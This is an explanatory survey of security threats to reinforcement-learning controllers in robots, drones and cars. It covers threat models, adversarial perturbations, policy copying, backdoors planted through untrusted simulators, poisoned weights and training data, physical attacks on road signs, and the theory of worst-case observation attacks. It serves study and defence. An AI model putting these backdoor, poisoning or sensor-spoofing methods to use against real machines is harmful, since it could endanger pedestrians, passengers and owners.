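# Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robots, Autonomous Vehicles and Other Physical Systems

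## How learned controllers moved from games into machines

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. A program scores the results, and over millions of attempts the network comes to favour the actions that score best. The method became famous in the 2010s through Atari video games and the board game Go. It now helps robots walk, drones race and some production cars navigate city traffic. Since about 2017, security researchers have studied how an attacker could make such systems fail by altering the sensor readings, the surroundings, the motor commands or the training.

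A *learned controller* is a neural network, trained at least partly by reinforcement learning, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine.

### One car in one lane

A controller that keeps a car in its motorway lane might adjust the steering ten times a second. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, the bend ahead and the grip of the tyres. The controller receives only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image and a speed reading, which may be blurred, late or wrong. Its *action* is a steering angle. During training, a program then calculates a *reward*, which might be one point for every tenth of a second near the middle of the lane, with a small deduction for jerking the wheel and 100 points off for leaving the lane.

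Nobody tells the network which steering angle was correct. It has only the rewards to go on, and they can come late, since a wheel turned too far may cost nothing for two seconds and then 100 points. Training therefore aims at the *return*, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A 100-point penalty twenty steps (two seconds) ahead counts for about 82 points in the current decision if γ = 0.99, but only about 12 if γ = 0.9, so training pushes the network much less strongly to avoid it.

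The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and "agent" is the usual word for the policy together with whatever body or software carries out its choices. The standard model of the whole arrangement is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states;
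- A, the set of possible actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R, the reward for each such step;
- γ, the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of security in this field, starts from the same model and adds sensor error. The agent receives oₜ = sₜ + αₜ, the true state plus noise, so an attacker who controls part of αₜ partly controls the policy's input.

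There are several ways to find a good policy. The Atari programs estimated Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and then picked the action with the highest estimate. That works well for a joystick with a handful of positions. For steering angles and joint movements, which vary continuously, engineers more often adjust the policy directly. They let it act with some randomness, compare the return it got with V(s), the return it gets on average from that state, and change the network's weights θ in proportion to

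∇θ log πθ(a | s) · (G − V(s)).

Actions that turned out better than average become more likely, and worse ones less likely. The rest is repetition on a very large scale.

### Training in simulation, running on hardware

A car that learned like this on a real motorway would leave its lane thousands of times before it learned to stay in it. Engineers therefore do most of the training in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and thousands of copies of the machine can practise in parallel. But no simulator quite matches the world. Real tyres grip differently, motors lag, and camera images are grainy. A policy trained on one simulated car tends to exploit details that the real car does not share.

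*Domain randomisation* is the usual remedy. At the start of each practice run the simulator draws fresh values for whatever the engineers are unsure about: the friction of the road, the weight of the passengers, the delay between command and wheel, the noise on the camera, a gust from the side. If ξ stands for one such draw and p for the distribution it comes from, training looks for the policy that maximises

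E over ξ ~ p of E[G₀ | π, ξ].

Such a policy has to steer in a way that works across the range of friction and mass values, rather than relying on any single value. With luck, the real car behaves like another sample from that range.

Because the formula is an average, a policy can do very well over random gusts and still fail on a sequence that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Laboratory attacks have succeeded against policies trained this way.

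Once the policy performs well enough, engineers freeze its weights and copy it to the onboard computer. Some teams adjust it further with data from the real machine, but it normally no longer learns during ordinary use. It runs in a loop in which software assembles sensor readings into an observation, the policy computes an action, and a lower-level controller converts the action into motor commands. A walking robot commonly repeats this loop about fifty times a second.

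### Where machines use it in 2026

Walking is the most established application. In a common design, the policy outputs a target angle for every joint, and a simple hand-written feedback rule converts the gap between target and actual angle into motor torque. The policy learns the gait through reinforcement learning, but people provide the reward, the feedback rule and the emergency stop. For humanoids, they often add recorded human movement for the policy to imitate. In 2024, Boston Dynamics added reinforcement learning to the walking software of Spot, its four-legged robot, which customers use at industrial sites. Learning has a smaller role in Spot, where the learned policy sets parameters for a hand-designed controller that still plans the motion.

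The best-documented case among drones is Swift, a research drone that a team from the University of Zurich and Intel presented in 2023. It won races against three champion human pilots. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, chose the total thrust and the turning rates a hundred times a second. A second network, trained on labelled images instead, found the gates in the camera picture, conventional software estimated the drone's position, and an ordinary flight controller drove the rotors. Swift flew a course of known gates, which is a far narrower setting than a delivery route over a town.

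Driving models are much larger, and their makers rely more heavily on recordings of human driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and text into motions or, here, a driving path. It has 34 billion parameters, most of them in a part that interprets the video and writes a short explanation of the situation. A smaller part of about two billion parameters produces the path as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera driving video together with the paths the cars took, according to the model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026).

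NVIDIA (2026) describes training the Alpamayo family in three steps. Engineers first build a set of driving clips with written explanations of each decision, then fine-tune the model on those explanations, and finally use reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and reward agreement between the explanation and the path. In the first Alpamayo model, the final step raised the quality of the explanations by 45% and their agreement with the driving by 37%. So most of the driving skill comes from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning refines it. Engineers also wrote by hand a simple equation of vehicle motion that keeps the paths physically possible.

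NVIDIA made Alpamayo 2 Super available for commercial use in August 2026, but the release is little evidence that it is used on roads. The published model runs in data centres, and NVIDIA had tested it only on an H100, a data-centre processor, where it filled most of the 80 gigabytes of memory. Carmakers are meant to *distil* it, which means training a much smaller network to reproduce its outputs, and then put the smaller network in the car. NVIDIA expected the first production cars with distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027. Marco Pavone, its director of autonomous vehicle research, has warned against treating downloads of the Alpamayo models, which had passed 600,000 in total, as evidence of deployment. The strongest evidence of Alpamayo driving on a street is for the first model, which NVIDIA ran in a test car in city traffic.

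Momenta, a Chinese company that supplies driving software to carmakers, gives reinforcement learning a bigger role and has taken it further towards use on ordinary roads. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025), the company's production software still relied on imitating human driving in April 2025. Its successor, R6, was based on reinforcement learning and entered production that August, according to ChinaEVHome's *Momenta Delivers In-House BMC 7X Chip for Vehicle Deployment* (2025). Momenta's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes three layers in the current generation, R7. A network first learns from recordings of real driving to predict how a traffic scene will unfold. Momenta then uses those predictions as a simulator. The driving policy, which makes the final decisions,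 practises in that simulator by reward and penalty over millions of runs. Momenta did not mention any hand-written safety rules at the launch, but the cars may still have them.

The dates for R7 take some untangling:

- In March 2026 Momenta announced that R7 would make its debut on the Volkswagen ID. ERA 9X, a large SUV, and would go first to "pioneer users".
- On 25 April Momenta declared that R7 had "entered mass production".
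- The half-year results, published later, nevertheless put its deployment in production cars from the third quarter.
- In August, for Sina Auto's *搭载Momenta R7 抢先试驾上汽大众ID.ERA 9X* (2026), reporters took an R7-equipped press car into Beijing's morning rush hour.
- By 3 September, according to Sina's *营收同比增长75.9%，Momenta R7世界模型落地多款量产车型* (2026), the ID. ERA 9X and a Cadillac hybrid, the XT5 PHEV, carried R7, and two more models were due to get it by software update.

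The Audi E7X was one of those two. Momenta's *A Legend Reborn* lists it among the world's first R7 cars, but says its R7 functions will not arrive until an update in the second half of 2026.

It is fair to conclude that a policy shaped by reinforcement learning was steering cars on Chinese public roads by the late summer of 2026. The number of cars is unclear. Momenta's systems are in more than a million vehicles, but that total covers every generation of its software, and its chief executive, Cao Xudong, said in September that the R7 roll-out was at a preliminary stage. The passenger cars offer assisted driving, with a person at the wheel. Momenta hopes to add functions in 2027 that take over the driving under set conditions, if the law allows, and planned to launch a robotaxi with R7 in the last quarter of 2026. The software also changes fast, so a security test may cover a version that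 is soon replaced. On 29 October, less than two months after Cao's remark, Eastmoney's *Momenta即将发布R7 Ultra世界模型，安全性能表现提升5倍* (2026) reported that a successor with five times as many parameters was on its way.

### What a machine has and a game lacks

Neural networks were already vulnerable to adversarial perturbations before any of these products existed. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a network's output wrong. In the best-known example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier had labelled correctly with 58% confidence. For each pixel, they calculated whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error, then shifted the pixel by less than one per cent in that direction. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99%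 confidence.

The attacker changes the network's output by replacing the input x with x + δ, keeping the size of δ below a limit ε, the *perturbation budget*. Random noise of the same size would almost never do this, because it pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one. A policy that steers from camera images is also a neural network that takes an image as input, so the same attack can change its output from "straight on" to "left". Researchers first showed this kind of attack on policies in 2017, using agents that played video games.

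A game-playing agent loses points when it is fooled. It receives its images through the memory of a single computer, and anyone who can alter them there could probably alter the score as well. A self-driving car's camera records the street, where pedestrians, other drivers and people with paint or stickers can change the scene without breaking into a computer. Some games have opponents, but in Go, for example, an opponent can change the board only by placing stones where the rules permit.

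Street driving also produces noisier input than a game. An Atari frame is exact, but rain, dirt and low sun degrade the images from a car's camera. Engineers must therefore build a controller that tolerates odd readings instead of stopping at every one, which makes it easier for an attacker's manipulated readings to go unnoticed. Behzadan and Munir also note that many trained agents keep some randomness in their choices, so an odd action is not in itself a sign of interference.

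Developers can restart a game whenever an agent fails and count its failures over a million attempts, but a drone that hits a wall must be repaired or replaced. Tests on hardware are therefore few and expensive, and most knowledge of how learned controllers fail comes from simulators.

Physical machines also have to act in real time, whereas a turn-based game pauses until the player moves and a simulator can pause between frames. In NVIDIA's road test, the first Alpamayo model needed 99 milliseconds for one decision. A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) covers about two and a half metres in that time. A walking robot that makes fifty decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Any check for tampered input has to fit into the same interval or run in parallel, so a defence that works perfectly on stored images may be too slow.

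A mistake by a two-tonne car or a heavy robot can injure or kill people who never agreed to take part, and no later reward makes up for that. Average return, a sensible way to score a game, can hide a rare catastrophe among thousands of good runs.

Feedback is the subtlest difference, though games partly share it, because each action changes the next observation. Suppose an attack turns the example car one degree off its line at 25 metres a second, so that it drifts sideways at about 44 centimetres a second. With 80 centimetres between its side and the lane marking, the car has a little under two seconds, or some eighteen decisions, before it crosses. If the later observations are accurate, the policy steers back and the attack fails. If the false readings continue, or the drift puts the car in a position that was rare in training, each bad decision leads to the next. Tests on single images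 cannot show whether feedback will correct an error or make it worse.

Carmakers face the same problem without any attacker. The usual way to test a driving model is to play it a recording and compare its path with the one the human driver took. In NVIDIA's example, the model changes lanes during such a replay, but the car alongside doesn't react and stays on its recorded track. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator carries out each decision and computes the scene that follows. This can reveal collisions and departures from the road that a recording would not. NVIDIA built its training tool AlpaGym around this idea, and the company's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents it as a way to expose errors that compound from one decision to the next. As of August 2026, the tool supported only the smaller Alpamayo 1.5. Closed-loop testing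 matters at least as much for attacks, because an attacker can wait to interfere until the car has no room to recover.

In 2018, before most of this happened, Behzadan and Munir, two computer scientists at Kansas State University, argued that securing deep reinforcement learning was urgent. Researchers were taking it out of games and into driverless cars, robot arms, power grids and air traffic control, and the pair judged that robotics was already using it in deployed systems. Attackers have more reason to target a controller that moves physical equipment than one that plays Atari games. Yet work on the security of these methods was, in their words, "sparse and sporadic", and they doubted that defences built for image classifiers would simply carry over. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, so a defender can look for poisoned data by watching for a shift in that set. This check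 is less reliable for an agent that explores, because exploring constantly shifts its training data even when nobody is attacking it.

The survey offered little evidence for so strong a claim. Most of the attacks it covered targeted Atari games or small simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the danger to vehicles was largely an extrapolation. The survey has turned out to be right about adoption, though policies trained this way did not reach production cars in any number until about 2025. Adoption alone could not show whether attacks that work on games also work on machines.

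Behzadan and Munir's most durable point is that security differs from safety. Safety research on reinforcement learning tries to ensure that an agent does not learn to break a stated rule, such as "avoid collisions", while security research assumes that somebody is trying to make it break the rule. They argue that false sensor input can drive even a policy with a mathematical proof of safety into a collision. For example, a proof that a lane-keeping car never leaves its lane will normally assume that the car knows where the lane is, to within some stated error. If the proof allows for an error of ten centimetres and an attacker shifts the measured lane by a metre, the policy will still keep the car in the measured lane, which is now a metre to the side of the real one.

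## What an attacker can reach, know and want

An attacker might shift the measured lane by a metre, as in the last example, by painting the road or by breaking into the car's computer. Security researchers therefore begin with a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, what they can access, what they know, when they act and how much they can change.

Results about an attack hold only under its threat model, and many papers choose one for convenience. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed work on defending classifiers against small perturbations and concluded that most of it studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem.

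### Goals

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the kind of harm they cause. Attacks on *integrity* make the machine do the wrong thing, such as steering the wrong way in a bend. Attacks on *availability* stop it from working or from learning its task. Attacks on *privacy* extract information, which for learned controllers has mostly meant copying the policy.

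An attacker who wants a wrong action may accept any failure or seek a particular one. Attackers who accept any failure usually try to minimize the return. Those who seek a particular failure try to steer the machine into a chosen state, such as a certain dead end, which is generally harder.

A low return is a poor measure of danger, though. A robot that freezes on the pavement loses nearly all its return but hurts nobody, while one that cuts across a road to save time may earn a high return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an attack's success by how much it raises the safety cost, a separate score for unsafe behaviour, and its stealth by how much reward the agents still earn.

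### Points of access

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists four things an attacker can change during each control step, in order: the state s, the sensors' observation o of that state, the action a that the policy chooses, and the reward r. Each change must come from a feasible set, written B(s), B(s, o), B(s, o, a) and B(s, o, a, r) respectively, because some changes are physically impossible and others would expose the attacker.

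This notation distinguishes putting a sticker on a road sign from breaking into the vehicle's computer. The sticker changes s, and the camera reports the altered sign correctly. The person who placed it cannot edit the image, so B(s, o) contains only the true observation. An intruder in the computer can change o without touching the sign.

An attacker can also interfere from outside this sequence in three ways. Other people and vehicles can influence the machine through their behaviour. A simulator's developer can change how the simulated environment responds during training, and anyone who can replace the policy's weights can change the policy itself.

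| Point of access | What the attacker changes | Foothold required |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Signs, markings, lighting, objects in view | Presence at the spot, or a line of sight to it |
| Other agents | The movements of a nearby person, vehicle or robot | Control of one of them |
| Observations | Sensor data on its way to the policy | Equipment that feeds a sensor false signals from outside, or write access to the sensor link or onboard computer |
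| Actions | Commands on their way to the motors | Write access to the onboard computer, its internal network or the motor controllers |
| Rewards | Scores that the policy learns from | Write access to the training code, the training machine's memory or the stored data |
| Simulator | How the simulated world looks and reacts | Control of the simulator's code, or of a cloud service that runs it |
| Weights | The policy, or a network that feeds it | A model that the victim downloads, or write access to the training server, update system or machine |

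*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most published attacks perturb the state space, and that fewer target rewards or actions. But the paper counts observations, surroundings and training data as parts of the state space, so its findings are of little use for estimating how many attacks require breaking into the system rather than just placing a sticker.

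### Knowledge, and the theft of policies

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the policy, including its weights. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of it, perhaps the observations and rewards but not the training algorithm. A *black-box* attacker sees only the policy's inputs and outputs. Demontis and colleagues say that assuming full knowledge is unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst an attack could do.

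An outsider with money can make up for much of the inside knowledge they lack. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, describes an attacker who buys or rents the same model of car, shows it many signs and trains a look-alike network on its outputs. The attacker then computes perturbations against the look-alike. These often cause the original network to misread signs too, a property known as *transferability*.

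Copying a policy works in much the same way. The thief records pairs of observations and actions, (oᵢ, aᵢ), and in the simplest version trains a new network π̂ to make

Σᵢ ‖π̂(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

as small as possible. This is *imitation learning*, a standard way to teach a robot from demonstrations, except that the demonstrator has not agreed to teach. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, showed that it can produce replicas of policies, and used the replicas to prepare black-box attacks on the originals.

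In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and Zhang (2020) first trained a classifier to recognise, from a policy's actions alone, which family of algorithms had produced it. They then trained a copy of the policy by imitation, using an algorithm from that family. The copy made later attacks on the original much more successful. It also got past watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that owners plant in a network to prove that a copy is theirs. Demontis and colleagues distinguish between a copy that performs as well as the original and one that also makes the same mistakes. The second kind is more useful to an attacker, who is looking for mistakes. Demontis and colleagues know of no defence against this kind of theft.

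Stealing a policy from a machine on the street should be harder than these results suggest. A bystander with a video camera can record what a robot does but not what its sensors receive, so the attacker would have to guess the observation that goes with each action. An attacker who bought the robot would not have to guess if owners can read the sensor data.

An attacker's knowledge of the policy is separate from its access to the robot, though the term "black-box" tends to blur the two. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) knows nothing about the policy's parameters and sends it no test queries. It learns only from recordings of the task done safely, which may come from a different controller. Yet at every control step it reads the robot's current observation and alters it before it reaches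 the policy.

### Timing and budget

An attack can come at training time, before the policy is finished, or at run time, after engineers have frozen it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) notes that freezing a policy prevents retraining from introducing new faults. Freezing also gives an attacker a fixed target to practise against.

Run-time attackers also have to compute perturbations quickly. If this takes a second, a walking robot will have made about fifty decisions before the perturbation is ready. Attackers can avoid this delay by preparing a single perturbation in advance that works in many different states. Those who print a pattern on paper have to do this anyway.

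For a run-time attack, the perturbation budget ε usually caps the change to each number in the observation separately, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The size of the change this allows depends on the units. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can shift a distance in metres by up to ten centimetres, or an angle in radians by up to almost six degrees. The budgets in two papers may therefore not be comparable unless both scale their readings in the same way.

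Training-time budgets instead limit how often the attacker may intervene. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the attacker edits the stored states, actions and rewards after each practice run, before the learning algorithm uses them. A *poisoning rate* β limits the share of time steps in which the attacker may insert the trigger, the signal that later sets off the planted behaviour. Even a 1% rate allows a million insertions in a training run of 100 million steps.

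Gilmer and colleagues argue that limits on the size of a change to an image describe real attackers poorly. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel usually counts as a large change under these measures, even though it makes no difference to a person. Many attackers only need something that nobody finds suspicious, whether or not it is close to an original image. On a city street, that includes posters, graffiti, stickers and T-shirts with road signs on them.

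### A delivery robot and five attackers

A hypothetical delivery robot carries groceries along the pavement at 1.5 metres a second. Its learned controller turns camera images into a speed and a turning rate ten times a second. The developers built the controller on a downloaded vision network and trained it in another company's simulator. A simple circuit with no learning in it caps the speed, and it also cuts the motors when the bumper touches something. An operator can stop the robot remotely.

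A passer-by who tapes a printed pattern to a lamp post can touch only the robot's surroundings, and probably knows little about its network unless they have access to a similar robot. If the pattern is legible from nine metres away, the robot sees it for six seconds, or sixty decisions, while the viewing distance and angle steadily change. It is hard to make a pattern that works throughout, and *DARTS* notes that perturbations computed in the ordinary way tend to fail when the brightness changes. A working pattern might make the robot stop, or steer it off the kerb, where the bumper circuit would not help. But it would affect every robot that passed, and somebody would soon investigate. *SLAP* (2020) describes a more selective method for cars, in which the attacker aims a projector at a stop sign from anywhere with a clear view and switches it on for one chosen vehicle.

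A van driver can act on the robot only by driving. Gleave and colleagues write that other road users "cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels, or make a building disappear". But they can choose movements that the robot's policy handles badly. For example, the driver might creep forward at a crossing until the robot backs into a cyclist. The most effective movements may not look like an attack. In Gleave and colleagues' simulated contests, the learned adversaries won some games by lying on the ground in odd positions.

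Some of the problems the driver can cause don't come from a flaw in the network. For example, a rude driver can hold up a robot that correctly gives way to everyone. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving.

With write access to just the camera link, the intruder on the robot's network can alter observations. With access to the motor controllers, they can bypass the policy. With full control of the computer, they can also replace the policy's weights, disable the operator's stop button, and make the robot do almost anything within the limits of the speed and bumper circuit. Such an attacker is plausible, because researchers have found security flaws in robots' hardware, system software and applications.

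*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an insider at a simulator's maker can plant a *backdoor* in a robot's policy without going near the robot. The policy might, for instance, deliver groceries normally but accelerate when a certain marking comes into view, although the insider still needs someone to put the marking in front of the robot. Common robot simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the customer's own code computes the reward. The insider can therefore alter the images and the way the simulated world reacts, but can neither see nor change the rewards and does not know what task the customer has in mind. The tampering is hard to notice because it resembles ordinary domain randomisation, and the planted behaviour carried over to real laboratory robots. Many earlier backdoor attacks needed much deeper access, sometimes malware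 that could read and write the training machine's memory.

Someone who publishes altered weights can reach every team that downloads them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats pre-trained models and third-party plug-ins as supply-chain risks because the tampering happens before deployment. In this robot the downloaded part is the vision network, so the publisher controls the visual information the policy receives and might make a marked kerb look like flat pavement. The publisher cannot raise the speed cap or disable the bumper. The developers will probably train the network further on their own clean data, but Demontis and colleagues report that this has proved insufficient to remove a backdoor.

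### Attackers who already control the machine

A network intruder may have little reason to attack the neural network. If they can rewrite the camera images ten times a second, they may also be able to order the wheels to turn into the road. If they can reach only the camera link, they can replay yesterday's video of an empty pavement. Both attacks could cause a crash, and they require no knowledge of gradients or perturbation budgets.

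Gilmer and colleagues made a similar objection about attacks in the open. A subtly altered stop sign takes effort and expertise and may not work on a real car. Knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a broad survey of attacks on image classifiers, also describes hiding or removing the sign as easier.

The first reply is that the passer-by and the van driver have no access to the computer, so they can attack only through the robot's surroundings. This answers the objection about sensor streams but not the one about stop signs, since a passer-by can also kick the robot over or put a box on it. However, designers must prepare for the effects of crude methods, such as missing signs and covered cameras, because these also occur without an attacker, and the sensible response to a black image is to stop.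 A pattern that produces a clear but wrong reading gives the robot no reason to stop. The first reply therefore works for attackers who want a particular movement, but much less well for those who only want to disable the robot.

The second reply is that attackers often want to stay unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack is easier to deny and can last longer before anyone detects it, but they found no convincing real case in which a change had to be completely indistinguishable from the original. For an intruder, stealth might mean leaving consistent records. If the robot logs both the policy's output and the motor command, a forged command creates a mismatch, whereas a crash caused by altered images can look like an ordinary network error.

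*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack that performance monitoring would miss. The target is a policy that already earns the highest reward possible without breaking a safety limit. The attacker looks for false observations that make it earn even more, which it can do only by breaking the limit, so the robot becomes unsafe while its score improves. The attack works only if the attacker can alter the observations enough to cause this. A robot in service may not calculate a reward, but a manager who looks only at delivery times could be misled in the same way.

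The third reply is that limits and plausibility checks can block a forged command without catching a forged measurement. If the motor controller rejects speeds above 1.5 metres a second and any turn that would take the robot over the kerb, it will reject a forged order to turn hard into the road. But if the intruder shifts the measured position of the kerb by half a metre, the policy and the check both rely on the same false position, so the controller approves every command and the robot drives off the edge.

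An attacker can add a constant half-metre error to a sensor's readings without attacking the neural network. A computed perturbation becomes useful when the checks are stricter, for example when the software rejects readings that jump too far between frames or differ too much from a second sensor's. The attacker can then make only a small change and wants it to have the largest possible effect. Safeguards that do not depend on the falsified sensor, such as the force limits, physical stops and emergency brakes that Li and colleagues recommend, can limit the damage from either method.

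The objection therefore holds for an intruder who controls the motors and doesn't mind being discovered, because that intruder doesn't need to attack the neural network. It is weaker for an intruder who has limited access, strict checks to get past and a reason to stay hidden. It barely applies to the simulator insider or the publisher of altered weights, because neither controls the running robot and both reach it through the trained network.

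Much of the research still assumes the scenario in which the objection is strongest. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, assumes an attacker who has white-box knowledge and intercepts sensor data before the policy runs. It justifies the white-box assumption as a way to audit a system and expose weaknesses that less severe tests would miss. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but the results can only show how fragile a policy is within a given attack budget. They don't measure how likely anyone is to attack it this way.

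### What the surveys found

Demontis and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of attacks and defences, and the current version of their survey includes work from 2025. Their table of attacks on driving draws on thirteen papers. Most of these attacks target end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and most happen at run time. Researchers tested them mostly in simulators. Few tried their attacks on real cars or considered changes that someone could make in the physical world, and only a minority of the attacks worked under realistic black-box conditions. The studies often left out sensor noise, delays, weather and the time needed to compute a perturbation. None of the defences had been tested on a real vehicle.

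The survey suggests that the cost of self-driving cars explains much of this. It leaves out attacks aimed purely at perception or at the motor controllers, so it is a poor guide to the security of a whole car. But it does show that researchers have rarely tested the reinforcement-learning part outside a simulator. We don't know whether an attack that nobody has tried on a road would work there, and something as ordinary as rain might make it fail.

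Researchers have designed inputs that slow down other machine-learning systems. For a walking robot, a late response can be as bad as a wrong one, but Demontis and colleagues found no demonstration of such an attack against reinforcement learning.

*Safety in Embodied AI*, published in May 2026, covers more than 500 papers on machines that sense and act in the physical world. Li and colleagues organise it around the idea that each new ability brings new ways to attack. A face-recognition lock can be attacked only through its sensor input. A robot that also understands speech, plans routes, handles objects and remembers past jobs can be attacked through any of these abilities, and an error at an early stage can spread to later ones. If the delivery robot took spoken instructions, anyone within earshot would have another way to attack it.

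Testing is similar in the larger survey. Of the thirty entries in its table of adversarial attacks on robot control, eleven are black-box and only two list a physical robot among the test platforms. Many of the newer entries concern vision-language-action models, and much of the survey as a whole deals with vision and language systems. The figure of 500 papers therefore overstates how much is known about controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

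Researchers face ethical and legal limits as well as financial ones. Li and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically or legally run systematic tests in which a robot might injure someone, so the most serious outcomes are the hardest to study directly. Simulators fill part of the gap, but safety guarantees based on them often fail outside the laboratory, and attacks developed in them may fail there too.

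## What theory proves about attacks and guarantees

Experiments cover only the attacks that somebody tried, but a proof can cover every attack that a threat model allows, including ones nobody has thought of, without putting a robot at risk. The theory of learned controllers is mostly about attacks that falsify the controller's observations. It provides attackers with a general method for finding the worst attack on a given policy, but its guarantees for defenders are much narrower.

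### The best attack is itself a learning problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined a model that much of this work uses, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* or SA-MDP. It adds one part to the five of an ordinary MDP: for every state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may report in its place. Each step then runs as follows:

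1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the policy.
3. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | ŝ), as if ŝ were true.
4. The world moves on from the true state and reaches s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

The vehicle steers by ŝ, but whether it hits the wall depends on s.

Now suppose that engineers have frozen the policy. From the attacker's side, the policy is just another piece of machinery with fixed behaviour, like the tyres or the road. The attacker's "action" is the choice of ŝ, and the chance that it leads to s′ is

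P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a).

The attacker's reward is the negative of the vehicle's, so the attacker faces an MDP of their own, with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The proof penalizes every report outside B(s) heavily enough that the best attack never uses one.

So any method that can train a policy can also train an attack on it. If the policy has no memory, a best attack exists that needs neither memory nor randomness. Write Ṽ(s) for the return that the policy can expect from state s under that attack. It satisfies

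Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)].

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to Ṽ, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Since the formula includes Ṽ(s′), the attacker considers the future as well as the present, and may wait to attack until the vehicle is in a more vulnerable state. An attacker who treats each camera frame as a separate image to misclassify can't plan this way.

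Calculating the worst attack exactly requires a list of all the states, which is infeasible for camera images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore trained a second neural network to choose the false readings. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but must be able to run the policy many times and alter what it receives. However, nobody can prove that the trained attack is the worst one. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses the same result for testing, by freezing a defended policy and training a new attacker against it.

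The 2021 paper also gives an example without a neural network. An agent on a small grid follows a policy that is optimal when its readings are correct. The attacker can report any neighbouring square instead of the true one, and with the most damaging choice of false reports, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches its target. Fragile networks are therefore only part of the problem, because a policy that is optimal with correct readings can still be a bad one when an attacker falsifies them.

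### How much can a lie cost?

Zhang and colleagues also proved in 2020 a limit on the damage:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

with α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

- V(s) is the expected return from state s without an attack, so the left side is the largest loss from any starting state.
- D is the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the policy acts identically on the true and false readings, and 1 if it never does the same thing on both.
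- max |R| is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step.
- As the discount factor γ approaches 1, α grows very quickly.

If false readings barely change a policy's actions, they can't reduce its reward by much. Researchers used this result to justify a training method that penalises a policy for acting differently on similar readings.

A small example shows how useful the formulas are. A vehicle earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At each step there is a 20% chance, independent of earlier steps, that an obstacle is near. The vehicle brakes if its sensor reports "near" and drives on if it reports "far", and braking does not reduce its reward. If the sensor reports "far" when an obstacle is near, the vehicle crashes and earns nothing more. The attacker's best plan is to make the sensor report "far" whenever an obstacle is near.

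If c is the probability of a crash per step, the vehicle earns its point and then carries on with probability 1 − c. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 (1 − c) V, or

V = 1 / (1 − 0.9 (1 − c)).

| False readings that succeed | Crash probability c | Value | Chance of still running after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Half | 0.1 | 5.26 | 12% |
| All | 0.2 | 3.57 | 1% |

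In the middle row, the vehicle keeps more than half its discounted value, but at ten decisions a second it will probably crash within two seconds. Discounting gives little weight to the steps lost after the crash.

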